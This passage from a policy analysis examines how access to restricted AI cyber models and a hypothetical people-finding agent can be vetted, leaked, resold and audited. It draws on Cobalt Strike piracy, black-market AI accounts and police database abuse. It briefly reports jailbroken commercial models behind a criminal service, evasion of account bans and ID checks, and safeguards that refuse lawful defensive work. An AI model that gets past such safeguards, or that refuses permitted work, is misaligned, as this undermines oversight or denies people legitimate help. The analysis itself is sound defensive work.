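OpenAI presented its April expansion as fairer than a list of partners. "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers," Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters, according to Axios. OpenAI argues that attackers will get these capabilities anyway, and that a list of large companies leaves out many of the organisations they will attack. A small water utility, for example, may run old software and have hardly any security staff. OpenAI therefore wanted clear, objective criteria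 for access, which it could eventually apply automatically.

A short list has advantages too. When Apple or Microsoft fixes a flaw, the repair can reach everyone who uses the product, so a few partners can protect many people. Anthropic could also get to know 40 organisations far better than it could thousands of applicants, and a short list leaves fewer accounts that an employee could misuse or a thief could steal.

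OpenAI's own rules are less objective than its argument suggests. It considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is a matter of judgement and probably favours well-known firms. It also limited GPT-6 Cyber to a short list of users at first. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) attributes that decision to concern that the model could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands.

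Anthropic's and OpenAI's access policies for individuals have nearly reversed. Anthropic now lets verified researchers use its Mythos models with looser cyber safeguards, while OpenAI's Blue tier keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What the companies have published about results

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) says that thousands of defenders at 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak by September. It doesn't say how many had applied.

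The company has also reported many flaws, though its most detailed examples come from its own use of the models. Its staff used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and Google fixed the problem they reported. They also found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system and were still working with others on repairs in August.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser that Mozilla classed as high severity. Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after it received the reports. The model also wrote working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

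These results are good evidence that the models can help defenders and would help attackers too, but they don't show what approved outsiders have achieved. In OpenAI's own announcement, the chief technology officer of SpecterOps, a security firm with early access, said GPT-5.6-Cyber had finished in under a day work that earlier models hadn't solved in weeks, but this is only one customer's account.

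There is less evidence about lawful requests that the safeguards block. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading models. Anthropic warns approved users that its safeguards may still block permitted work, but doesn't say how often. GPT-5.6-Cyber failed to complete 5% of OpenAI's test requests, which may differ from the requests customers send.

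In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton, a security practitioner, compares Anthropic's programme with the checks banks run. A bank learns what is normal for each customer and looks for departures from it. Helton objects that Anthropic's safeguards reject actions because they look malicious, even though such actions are routine for a professional attacker. The remedy can be quick, however. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher who was blocked by Anthropic's safeguards in the morning and approved by its programme that afternoon.

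Neither company appears to have published how many applicants it rejected, how many approved users it caught misusing their access, or how often it refused approved users' lawful requests. Without the misuse figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the checks keep attackers out or mostly inconvenience defenders.

### What would carry over to people-finding

Most of the account controls would work for people-finding too. A process server could sign in with a security key and turn on people-finding only for requests that need it. This could stop an agent from looking up someone's address during an unrelated task, though it wouldn't stop a user who lies about why they need the address. A law firm could give access only to the staff who arrange for papers to be served. A list of approved network addresses would suit the firm's office better than a process server who works from his car.

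Limits on scope could also carry over to identification and search. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope researchers set. The same training would suit the address tier of the illustrative design, which covers only the person named in the case.

Anthropic lets a security firm with the right approval use Claude on a customer's behalf, provided that the firm's own staff review the work and the customer never sees the model's raw output. Under a similar rule, a process server could deliver a summons and give the client proof of delivery without revealing the address, if the court's rules allow that.

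The rule about targets is much harder to copy. A defender can prove that she controls a website by putting a code the provider chooses on it, or she can show written permission from its owner. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to rely largely on customers' promises about this, though they could check more. The woman in the example has no owner who could give permission. A court can authorise the process server to deliver papers to her, and she can authorise a search for herself. Her brother has neither authorisation, and he lacks the kind of public record that an independent researcher builds by reporting flaws.

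The argument for broad access is also weaker for people-finding. When more defenders look for flaws, they can repair more of them, and a repaired flaw is of little use to an attacker, which is why OpenAI wants defenders to have a head start. But finding the woman's address doesn't make her safer, even if the searcher is honest, unless she is the one searching and can get the page taken down.

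## How restricted access reaches people who were not approved

A people-finding service could turn the former partner away and still help him if he uses access it gave to someone else. Makers of hacking tools have had this problem for more than a decade, and AI companies now have it too. Unapproved users get access in four main ways.

| Route | What the unapproved user has | Can the provider cut them off? |
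|---|---|---|
| Copied product | A program that runs on their own computer | No |
| Stolen account or key | A customer's login, or the secret code that the customer's software uses to connect | Yes, once somebody notices |
| Reseller | Answers passed on from accounts that the reseller controls | Yes, but the reseller can switch to another account |
| Approved insider | Whatever someone with genuine access chooses to share | Yes, if the provider can find the insider |

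A company that hosts its model can rule out copying unless someone steals the weights, but a company that distributes its product to customers can't. The history of Cobalt Strike is an unusually long record of what may happen when a company distributes a product that can be copied.

### How Cobalt Strike's seller screened buyers

Cobalt Strike lets security testers imitate an attacker who has already broken into a network. The tester controls the infected computers from a server and tries to get further in. Criminals want to do the same, so the seller has to decide whom to trust. The product dates from 2012, and the software company Fortra has owned it since 2020.

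Fortra checks every order and trial request for signs of deception. It considers the customer's location and whether they have a plausible use for the tool, and it checks foreign customers against US sanctions lists. Some customers must also sign a statement about permitted uses. The licensed program adds a customer identifier to the files it generates, which can link an attack to the buyer. Fortra also makes the trial version worse at evading security software.

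Asking applicants how they would use the tool exposed at least one impostor. In a post on the Cobalt Strike website, the tool's creator describes a trial request from a detective in a small-town police department. The department was real, and the request came from its email domain. But the company couldn't see why such a small force would need to simulate attacks on networks, so it refused. A few days later it received a reply in strange English from a sender named after a brand of photocopier. The company concluded that somebody had hacked the department, and phoned to warn it.

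An identity check alone might have approved that request, even though few small police departments need an attack simulator. A people-finding service would have more trouble judging whether a stated need is plausible, because almost anyone could have a lost sister.

The creator accepted that screening reduces the risk without removing it. According to leaked chats that Krebs on Security (2022) examined, the ransomware gang Conti got around it by spending $60,000 to have a legitimate company secretly buy a valid licence for the gang. About half of the money seems to have paid for the licence, and the rest went to the company. The vetting therefore roughly doubled the price, but $60,000 was only about 0.03% of Conti's 2021 revenue, which was at least $180 million.

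### How cracked copies spread

Most criminals got the tool more cheaply by downloading pirated copies. The UK's National Crime Agency says they have done this since the mid-2010s, using illegal marketplaces and the dark web. The tool's official training guides and videos made it easy to use even for people with little skill.

These were "cracked" copies, generally older versions that criminals had altered to use without permission. *Nighthawk*, a post by MDSec, a British company that sells a rival tool, identifies trial copies run on prospective customers' own computers as one likely source of leaks. The security firm Recorded Future (2021) judged that any attacker could by then obtain some version of Cobalt Strike.

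In the same year, Amnesty International reported that a group called Ocean Lotus had used the tool against Vietnamese human rights defenders. Greg Darwin, who ran the product, replied that the company vetted everyone who bought it but that attackers would inevitably get pirated versions (Darwin (2021), in *Business & Human Rights Resource Centre Response*). The company could have vetted every buyer and Ocean Lotus could still have used the tool, because vetting buyers does not control who uses copies.

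Cracked copies caused great harm. According to Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023), criminals used them in attacks on the government of Costa Rica and on Ireland's health service. In the Irish attack, they hijacked more than 80% of the health service's IT system. Microsoft also links more than 68 ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries to ransomware families associated with cracked copies, though this does not establish that a cracked copy was used in each attack. Microsoft's figure of roughly 1.5 million devices in two years counts attempted infections, not successful ones.

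### The court order and the police operation

On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group that helps healthcare organisations share information about threats, to disrupt the criminals' servers. They could notify internet providers, which would help take the servers offline and cut the criminals off from infected computers. The case also included copyright claims, because the criminals had altered Microsoft's and Fortra's code. Microsoft described the action as "not one and done" and expected the criminals to try again.

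In the last week of June 2024, the National Crime Agency led an operation with forces from six other countries against 690 malicious installations of Cobalt Strike, spread over 129 internet providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week, 593 (86%) were offline. The agency had worked towards this for more than two and a half years. An operator whose server is taken offline still has a copy of the program and can install it on another server.

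Fortra's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing Cobalt Strike*, published in March 2025, reports that the number of unauthorised copies observed "in the wild" had fallen by 80% in two years, and that the partners had seized more than 200 malicious domains. The average time between detecting an unauthorised copy and taking it down had dropped to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. Bob Erdman, who leads research and development at Fortra, mostly credited automation for the faster takedowns, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

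### Separating vetting from takedowns

Fortra is the only source for the 80% figure. News reports, including The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*, attribute it to the company. Fortra gives the percentage but not the number of copies it is based on.

It is also hard to interpret. ITPro's *Cobalt Strike abusers have been dealt a hammer blow* describes it as a fall in the copies observed on a daily basis. A daily count depends on how long each server lasts as well as on how many criminals set one up:

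Servers running = new servers per day × average number of days each stays online

Suppose criminals start 20 servers a day and each stays online for 35 days, so that 700 are running on a typical day. If faster takedowns cut that time to 7 days, only 140 are running, a fall of 80%, though criminals start as many servers as before. These numbers are invented, but Fortra did get faster at takedowns, so shorter server lifetimes probably account for at least part of its 80% drop. Shorter-lived servers still help victims, because attackers have less time to use them.

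Vetting can't explain much of the fall, because the seller was screening buyers well before 2023 and cracked copies spread anyway. Takedowns are a more likely cause, but Fortra also added new licensing controls to the product. Some criminals may also have moved to other tools, which would lower Fortra's count even if they attacked just as often. Erdman told ITPro that he expected attackers to use rival tools more, and to move their servers to regions where Fortra and the police have more trouble reaching them.

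Vetting stopped the false detective and made Conti pay a middleman. But nobody knows how many criminals it kept away from the tool altogether, because those the seller refused could look for a pirated copy.

Similar takedowns would also be difficult for people-finding agents. Cobalt Strike's users need a server that stays in contact with their victims' computers, and investigators can find such servers on the internet. A copied people-finding agent could run on a laptop and send ordinary web searches, so there would be no control server to shut down. Police could still go after websites that distributed the program.

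### Why a hosted service can revoke access

A program that runs on a customer's own computer has to check its licence there, so someone with enough skill can remove the check and run the program without the seller's permission. Fortra has changed Cobalt Strike to defeat the methods used to crack earlier versions, but those changes don't affect the cracked copies already in circulation.

MDSec tried to learn from this when it decided in 2021 to sell its tool, Nighthawk. It asks who ultimately owns each company that wants to buy, because it expects criminals to set up shell companies. It sells at least three licences at a time, which excludes individuals and very small firms. It doesn't hand out trial copies, and the few prospective customers who insist on trying the tool must use it in an isolated lab on MDSec's systems. Every copy is unique and carries hidden marks that identify the customer.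 MDSec said it had seen no abuse and could revoke a licence if it did, but conceded that "any licensing system can be cracked".

The provider of a hosted model checks permission on its own server each time a request arrives. When it closes an account, the next request from that account fails. It can also add a safeguard for every user at once, without waiting for anyone to install an update.

In June 2026, Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all its customers to comply with a US government directive to prevent foreign nationals from using them, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Fortra couldn't disable every copy of Cobalt Strike in the same way. Revoking access can also harm honest users. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives objected in a letter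 that it was dangerous to take away defenders' best tools "without a good reason".

Revoking access can't take back an address that the former partner already has. It also removes only the account, so the person behind it can regain access if replacement accounts are for sale.

### The market in ordinary AI accounts

John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, says that underground sellers offer access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%. The most expensive ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions cost up to $200 a month, which a 97% discount would reduce to $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the AI company bans the first account. 龙玥 reports these details in *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn about Hultquist's interview with the Financial Times.

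Some of this access is stolen. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the security firm Bitsight's study of 16 criminal forums between February and August 2026. One seller offered an automated hacking tool that ran on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software connect to a model, so the key's owner pays for the attack. Bitsight couldn't verify the seller's claim that the tool had produced 1,072 findings on 199 computers.

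Other sellers get their access by fraud. They open accounts in bulk to collect free credits, or they run up bills they never pay (Papp, 2026, *Cheap AI Token Resellers*). The customer sends a request to the reseller, which forwards it to the AI company and passes back the answer. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* reports that one such service had nearly 900 active users, a number its operators revealed through a configuration error.

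Much of the demand comes from China, where Anthropic and OpenAI don't allow people to use their models. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026), an investigation for the legal publication Lawfare, describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT. Resellers like these advertise openly, take payment in yuan and use accounts registered abroad. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* cites an Anthropic report that one network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts, though Anthropic linked that network to Chinese laboratories copying its models' abilities, not to retail customers.

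Many of the buyers just want a good model. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* found that Claude was especially popular with Chinese programmers, who preferred it to local models for writing code. Their purchases show that people can evade a ban on a country, but not that they can evade a restriction on a capability, because Claude refuses the same requests on an ordinary account whoever has paid for it.

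Criminals also try to get past the refusals. Google reported in February 2026 that an underground service called Xanthorox claimed to have its own model but actually relied on commercial models that its operators had jailbroken. Google disables the accounts it finds behind such services.

Buyers can't be sure what they are getting either. German researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center audited 17 resellers and found that many substituted other models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off*. A service sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with nearly 84% for the real model.

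### Why bans alone don't close the market

Qian argues that the market for resold accounts survives bans because almost nobody handles every step. One group creates accounts, another verifies them, and a third finds customers. If an AI company shuts down one reseller, somebody else can connect the same suppliers and customers.

Papp reports a different approach, which is to make each account cost the seller more. Let c be the cost of obtaining an account, u the value at list prices of what customers can use before the provider bans it, and d the fraction of the list price that they pay. Then:

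Seller's profit per account = du − c

In a hypothetical example, a seller spends $30 to set up an account and charges customers a tenth of the list price. If customers use $1,000 worth of the model before the provider bans the account, the seller receives $100 and makes $70. If the ban comes after $200 worth, the seller receives $20 and loses $10. Identity checks raise the setup cost (c) and good monitoring lowers the usage before a ban (u), so each makes the other more effective.

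This works against sellers who offer large amounts of cheap computing. It would work badly against address sellers, because a single answer can be worth far more than the computing used to find it. Liam Youens paid Docusearch $109 for Amy Boyer's workplace. At that price, a seller with a $30 account would make a profit on the first search, before the provider had seen any pattern.

### Evidence about verified accounts

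Nearly all of this evidence concerns ordinary accounts, which anyone can open with an email address and a payment method. It provides little information about how often unapproved people get into verified tiers such as OpenAI's Daybreak Red or Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. An API key stolen from an ordinary customer doesn't unlock the capabilities in those tiers, and OpenAI also requires individual Daybreak users to have hardware keys, which are much harder to steal remotely.

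The closest evidence on identity checks comes from Anthropic, which now asks some users for photo ID and a live selfie. According to Tom's Hardware, which relays Qian's research, resellers responded by paying people in lower-income countries to complete the checks in person. Because the documents and faces are genuine, better forgery detection wouldn't help. The earlier black market for Worldcoin, a project that registers people by scanning their eyes, gives some idea of the price. Sellers offered scans from Cambodia and Kenya for less than $30.

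Still, a recruit like this has only an identity to sell, and an account in a professional tier would also require a licence, an employer or a record of security work. A tier that requires only an identity, like the relay in the illustrative design, would be easier to enter this way, and the former partner could then write to the woman under a stranger's name.

There has been one widely reported case of unauthorised use of a restricted cyber model. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview regularly since the day Anthropic announced that it would release the model to a limited number of companies. They got in partly through a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor or was one himself (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked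 Anthropic's AI model Mythos*).

The evidence for this is fairly good. Bloomberg's source supplied screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). At the time, Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. The source said the group had not used the model for hacking, so the case is evidence of a failure of access control rather than an attack.

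The group came in through a supplier and not through one of the roughly 40 approved organisations, so this also wasn't a failure to vet customers. David Lindner, security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access too, and that a leak "was bound to happen".

Simple arithmetic supports him. If each of n people has a probability p of leaking access, independently of the others, then:

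Chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in 1,000 and 2,000 people have access, the chance is about 86%. If each of the 40 organisations allowed only 25 people to use the model, n would be 1,000 and the chance would still be about 63%. p is a guess, but the calculation shows why counting approved organisations understates the risk. Limits on the number of users, which Anthropic now sets for its higher tiers, help less than one might hope when there are many organisations.

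### An approved user who sells answers

The former partner could get the answer without a leaked account by paying an approved process server to run one search. The process server would log in himself, so he would have the hardware key and pass every check on his identity and licence. The provider could forbid this, as OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers to resell access, but it could enforce the rule only if somebody noticed.

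Hieu Minh Ngo passed a seller's checks, then sold answers from its records database to customers the checks were meant to exclude. Conti's front company also passed a seller's checks and did something similar with software.

A provider can make such sales harder by approving only narrow searches. If the process server's licence lets him look up anyone, he can sell anyone's address. Under the address tier of the illustrative design, he could sell the woman's address only if a court case named her.

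## What audit logs record and whether they catch misuse

If an approved process server sells the woman's address, the provider's audit log may hold the only evidence. He will probably have sold it before anyone reads the log, but the log can still help the provider catch him, and knowing that may deter him.

Police search systems offer the best evidence on how well audit logs work against misuse, because their users have passed background checks and may search only for official reasons. Much of the recent evidence concerns Flock, a US company whose roadside cameras record passing licence plates in a database that police can search. Flock logs every officer's searches, but some officers have still used the database to stalk women.

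### What a log should hold

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers record an agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, including how retrieved information influenced its decisions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds the chain of delegation and each decision to allow or block a step. For a people search, that suggests these fields:

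| Field | Entry for the process server | Misuse it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Verified user | His licence number and login | Searches after his licence has expired |
| Delegating party | The law firm that hired him | A search run as a favour |
| Stated purpose | Serving papers, with the case number | A case that doesn't exist |
| Target | The woman named in the summons | Someone the case doesn't involve |
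| Queries | Every search the agent ran | A switch to another person partway through |
| Pages retrieved | The pages, or a list of whom they identify | Names that the agent found but left out of its answer |
| Answer | The address | More detail than his tier allows |
| Reviewer | Who approved the search, and when | A missing check |

Recording the delegating party matters because people with access run searches for people without it. In Hall County, Georgia, a deputy resigned after running ten Flock searches for a co-worker, according to the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), a list of cases involving automated licence plate readers. When an agent acts for the user, a delegation token could supply this information. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends giving each step a code that links it to the step that triggered it, so that a reviewer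 can trace a request through several agents.

A log that records only final answers would miss many identifications, because agents in Wen and Li's tests often retrieved a name and then left it out of the answer. In these cases the log would contain no identification, even if the user could read the name in the search results.

The log should include refused requests too. Have I Been Flocked, a campaign site that compiles police search logs, objects in *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* that Flock doesn't log the searches its filters reject, so an officer can choose another reason and try again with no record of the first attempt. If someone trying to find a former partner gives three different reasons and only the third is accepted, a log that holds only the third makes the request look legitimate.

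### Tamper evidence

A user who misuses the service may want to erase their log entries, and a provider may want to hide its own failure. A tamper-evident log makes changes to past entries detectable. Software converts each entry into a short code, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters a single character. Each new entry contains the hash of the previous one. If an employee edits entry 500, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 501, and correcting that copy changes entry 501's hash, which then no longer matches the copy in entry 502.

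An employee who controlled the whole log could change an entry and recalculate every later hash. The provider can guard against this by regularly sending the latest hash to an outside auditor, who would notice that the rewritten log no longer produces it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes using a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to rewrite, for this purpose.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that checking an agent's actions before they ran and keeping tamper-evident records added a median of only 8.3 milliseconds.

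An audit log that nobody can alter can still contain false entries, because an officer can enter a false reason for a search or use someone else's account. A Flock spokesperson told The Marshall Project (2026) that nobody can change the company's logs afterwards, so officers can't hide what they did. But the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* describes an Indianapolis officer who allegedly tracked his ex-wife more than 1,000 times with a colleague's login. Even an unalterable log would record those searches under the colleague's name.

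### Police databases

In 2016 the Associated Press requested records from all 50 US states and about three dozen large police departments for *Across US, Police Officers Abuse Confidential Databases*. It found that police officers and employees who misused databases were fired, resigned or were suspended more than 325 times between 2013 and 2015. In more than 250 other instances, they received reprimands, counselling or similarly light punishment.

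The true number was surely higher. Some departments supplied no records, and Florida reported hundreds of violations without saying how often it had disciplined anyone. The count also leaves out misuse that nobody noticed.

Agencies discovered some cases through audits, some while investigating other misconduct, and some because the target grew suspicious and complained. The Associated Press doesn't say how many were discovered each way. But a database administrator at the Illinois State Police said that if an agency's officers ran 10,000 queries in a month, she had no way to know which were improper unless somebody complained.

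A determined auditor can find much more possible misuse. In 2013 a legislative audit in Minnesota found that over half of the 11,000 law enforcement staff who used a state driver database had made searches that appeared questionable. Many of those searches may have been innocent, but they involved more than 5,500 people in one state, while the reporters found only several hundred punishments nationwide over three years.

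### Licence-plate cameras

The Washington Post counted at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of misusing plate readers, in an investigation republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026). In 26 cases, investigators or prosecutors said the officers had spied on current or former partners, former partners' new partners, or women they wanted to meet. Seven weeks later, the Post's count had reached at least 100 police employees, according to Slashdot's *Five Police Officers Criminally Charged for Misusing Flock Cameras in Indianapolis* (2026). The increase probably reflects closer scrutiny more than a sudden rise in stalking.

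The cases came to light in several ways:

| Place | Alleged searches | How the misuse came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Braselton, Georgia | About 600 | The police chief told his ex-girlfriend he had looked her up once; she found the rest on Have I Been Flocked |
| Milwaukee, Wisconsin | Nearly 180 | The targets looked up their plates on the same site |
| Menasha, Wisconsin | Not stated | An ex-girlfriend complained to another police department |
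| Pinellas County, Florida | 300 | Reporters noticed a pattern in the department's audit data |
| Little Rock, Arkansas | 28 | The department ran an audit |

The Institute for Justice says internal investigations first uncovered only a few of the dozens of stalking cases it reviewed, and most came to light after victims went to the police. The institute is suing to stop police from searching plate data without a warrant. Its list of cases relies largely on press reports, which may favour cases with a victim willing to talk.

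Routine audits have become more effective since April 2026, when Flock released an optional tool that looks for suspicious patterns, such as repeated searches for one car. The Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) reports that Georgia agencies mostly began to discover misuse after the tool's release. In Savannah, the tool led to the firing of six police employees (Croft, 2026, *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool*). The logs had existed for years, but few departments seem to have studied them closely.

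An internal audit also depends on an honest auditor. In Braselton, the suspect ran the police department. In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged an internal affairs detective who had investigated a colleague's misuse of Flock and then allegedly misused it himself. A people-finding service would have the same problem with a one-person investigation firm whose owner reviews his own searches.

### What a clean audit proves

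Atlanta police audited 115,578 Flock searches from 2026 and flagged about 79 for further review (Abusaid, 2026, *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers*). In November, while still investigating the 79, the department said that the other 99.93% complied with its policy and training (95.5 WSB, 2026, *Atlanta police audit finds majority of Flock searches complied with policy*). Neither report explains how the auditors established that more than 115,000 searches were proper, which matters because an abusive search can look routine.

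A search can also look unusual without being abusive. WSB-TV's *Police tighten Flock camera policy, one chief says* (2026) reports that Flock's tool flagged 32 searches in McDonough, Georgia, and that the police found no violations. FOX6's *Milwaukee police audit shows Flock camera uses, possible misuse* (2026) describes 24 "outlier uses" from one month, including a search for a car used to abduct a five-year-old. Officers looking for a kidnapper may check the same plate repeatedly, as a stalker does.

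Random checks often cover very few searches. In *Biannual Flock Audit* (Goin, 2026), police in Lincoln, California, reviewed 15 searches and judged all of them legitimate, although two lacked a case number. Even if 18% of all searches were abusive, a random sample of 15 would include no abusive ones about one time in 20.

Arrests show that Flock's tool catches some violators, but the ACLU of South Dakota, a civil liberties group, points out that nobody knows whether it catches 95% of them or 5%, because the total number is unknown.

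Audits work better when the log shows the forbidden use. An audit in Columbus, Ohio, found more than 15,000 immigration-related searches among almost 20 million, according to WYSU's *Columbus police says it will stop using Flock technology if asked* (2026). *Feds ‘improperly’ accessed S.F. license-plate surveillance data, audit finds* (Vân Neely, Fahmy and Rivano Barros, 2026) reports that an audit in San Francisco found improper searches by federal agencies. An auditor can find such searches by looking for an agency's name or a type of offence, but a stalker's search is harder to find because its entry may show an approved officer and an ordinary reason.

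### Vague and false reasons

Many entries in the reason field are useless. During its lawsuit against Norfolk, Virginia, the Institute for Justice found that officers gave "cj", "stolen" or "inv" as the reason for nearly a third of 230,000 searches. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la", and nobody noticed. In Joplin, Missouri, a campaign group found that 85% of searches had a one-word justification and less than 3% had a link to a criminal case.

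Other entries give plausible but false reasons for a search. The Menasha officer admitted labelling searches for his girlfriend's car as "welfare" checks, according to a criminal complaint.

To improve its audit log entries, Flock has required officers since December 2025 to choose an offence type from a fixed list, according to Colwell's *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety*. The list makes the logs easier to sort, but an officer can choose a false offence as easily as type one.

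In *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026), Flock's chief executive promised stronger measures. By the end of 2026, every police search will need a case code, except emergency searches, which a supervisor must review. All police customers will also have to use the audit tool, and Flock will suspend users whose behaviour looks abnormal until an administrator has reviewed it.

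A case number helps an auditor catch misuse only if the auditor checks whether the target of the search is connected to the case. A police officer in Evansville, Indiana, used a real case number to hide face searches he ran for personal reasons, according to his chief. In the illustrative design, the address tier checks the target against the case before it releases anything.

### Face recognition

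The Evansville officer used Clearview for personal searches even though it is restricted to government customers. His department found out in 2024, when it audited its use of the software before renewing the contract. According to The Record's *Indiana cop who used Clearview AI facial recognition tech for personal reasons*, he had run far more searches than his work could explain. With a longer contract, the audit might have come later, and it probably wouldn't have caught an officer who ran only one personal search.

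Reviews of face recognition have also exposed careless use. Police in New York skipped a supervisor's check on about a third of roughly 26,000 face searches, according to *Biometrics* (2026), a blog post by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software. Software can easily find a missing check in a log, but it is harder to find a supervisor who approves every search without looking.

Some mistakes happen after the search. Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026) summarises The Guardian's report on what inspectors of British police forces found. Some investigators didn't know a face match was only a lead, and some acted on possible matches without making enough further enquiries. A search log can show that an officer received a match, but an inspector has to read the case file to see what the officer did with it.

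### Finding 500 abusive searches in a million

In a hypothetical example, users of a people-finding service run 1,000,000 searches a month, of which 500 are abusive. A detector catches 90% of the abusive searches and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It raises 20,440 alerts, of which 450, or 2.2%, are correct. At ten minutes per alert, reviewing them would take about 3,400 hours a month, enough work for 21 full-time staff.

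The provider could try other methods, alone or together with the detector:

| Method | Searches to review | Abusive searches among them | Share that are abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 20,440 | 450 | 2.2% |
| Random review of as many searches | 20,440 | About 10 | 0.05% |
| Complaints from notified targets | 750 | 150 | 20% |
| Detector alert and a complaint | 147 | 135 | 92% |
| Detector, with per-case quotas | 20,080 | 90 | 0.4% |

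Random review finds very little abuse, but it can reveal what the detector misses, and no user can be sure of avoiding it. It works best against people who search repeatedly. If reviewers check a random 1% of searches, someone who runs 600 abusive searches has a 99.8% chance of having at least one checked, compared with 1% for someone who runs a single search.

The Flock cases are limited evidence about people-finding. A stalker who follows a car has to keep searching because the car moves, which leaves a pattern in the logs, but a former partner looking for a woman's address may need to search only once. The detector's 90% catch rate is therefore probably far too high an estimate for a service that finds addresses.

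Notifying targets helps because the woman knows things that no reviewer does. She would recognise her former partner's name, or know that she has no court case. The table assumes that notices reach 60% of targets, that half of the notified targets with a real reason to complain do so, and that one in 1,000 of the others complains by mistake. The combined row also assumes that complaints and alerts are independent.

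Choosing when to send a notice is difficult. If it arrives immediately, someone who wants to avoid a summons can leave before the process server comes. But a 60-day delay may be too long to protect someone in danger. Liam Youens killed Amy Boyer 37 days after he got her workplace address. A provider could notify people on a protected list immediately and others after a delay, though many people at risk wouldn't be on the list.

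A quota limits how many people a user can look up for each case. In the table, it blocks 400 of the 500 abusive searches and no legitimate ones. The detector then catches 90 of the remaining 100 but still raises 19,990 false alarms. The quota therefore lowers the share of alerts that are real even though it prevents most of the abuse, so that share alone is a poor measure of a provider's controls.

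In Gwinnett County, Georgia, police officers must now justify a license plate search to a supervisor, who decides whether it is necessary and runs it, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Inside the Gwinnett County police audit that exposed license plate data abuse*. At a million searches a month, this would require far more staff than reviewing the alerts.

### A record of who is looking for whom

The log would be dangerous if the wrong person read it. It could show which people a law firm plans to sue, or which former employees a journalist is trying to reach. If it stores answers, it also contains the addresses that the access rules are supposed to protect. The former partner could then bribe an employee to read the log and get an address without passing any check.

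Public logs let the targets in Braselton and Milwaukee discover the searches, but a criminal suspect could also look up his plate and learn that the police are looking for him. In December 2025, Flock removed officers' names and licence plates from the logs it shares across its network, citing officer safety and active investigations. Have I Been Flocked's *Two Tales of Real-World Flock Abuse* objects that this also prevents stalking victims and outside auditors from spotting suspicious searches.

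A people-finding service could instead let people verify their identity and ask whether anyone has searched for them. The woman could check her own log entries without seeing anyone else's. The service would need a live face comparison here too, and its reply shouldn't include her address.

The provider can also limit what its own staff see. It could encrypt the addresses and retrieved pages, and require two people to approve before anyone opens them. For routine monitoring, it could replace each target's name with a code, so staff could see that a user had looked up the same person 30 times without learning who that person was. The provider would need to generate the codes with a secret key, because otherwise someone could compute the codes for a list of names and look for matches.

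### How long to keep the log

Misuse can take years to surface. In August 2026, Georgia investigators arrested a former police officer over Flock searches from 2024 and 2025, according to Croft. If the police had deleted the search log after 30 days, investigators would have had little evidence. Flock now recommends deleting records of license plates captured by its cameras after seven days, but an agency can keep records of its officers' searches for longer.

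A people-finding service could likewise keep different fields for different periods. It could keep the user, the purpose and the coded target for several years, because they take little space and reveal less if they leak. US law already requires companies that resell motor vehicle records to keep such details for five years. The service could delete the retrieved pages and the address after a few months unless someone complains, but it would then lose the best evidence of what the agent had found.

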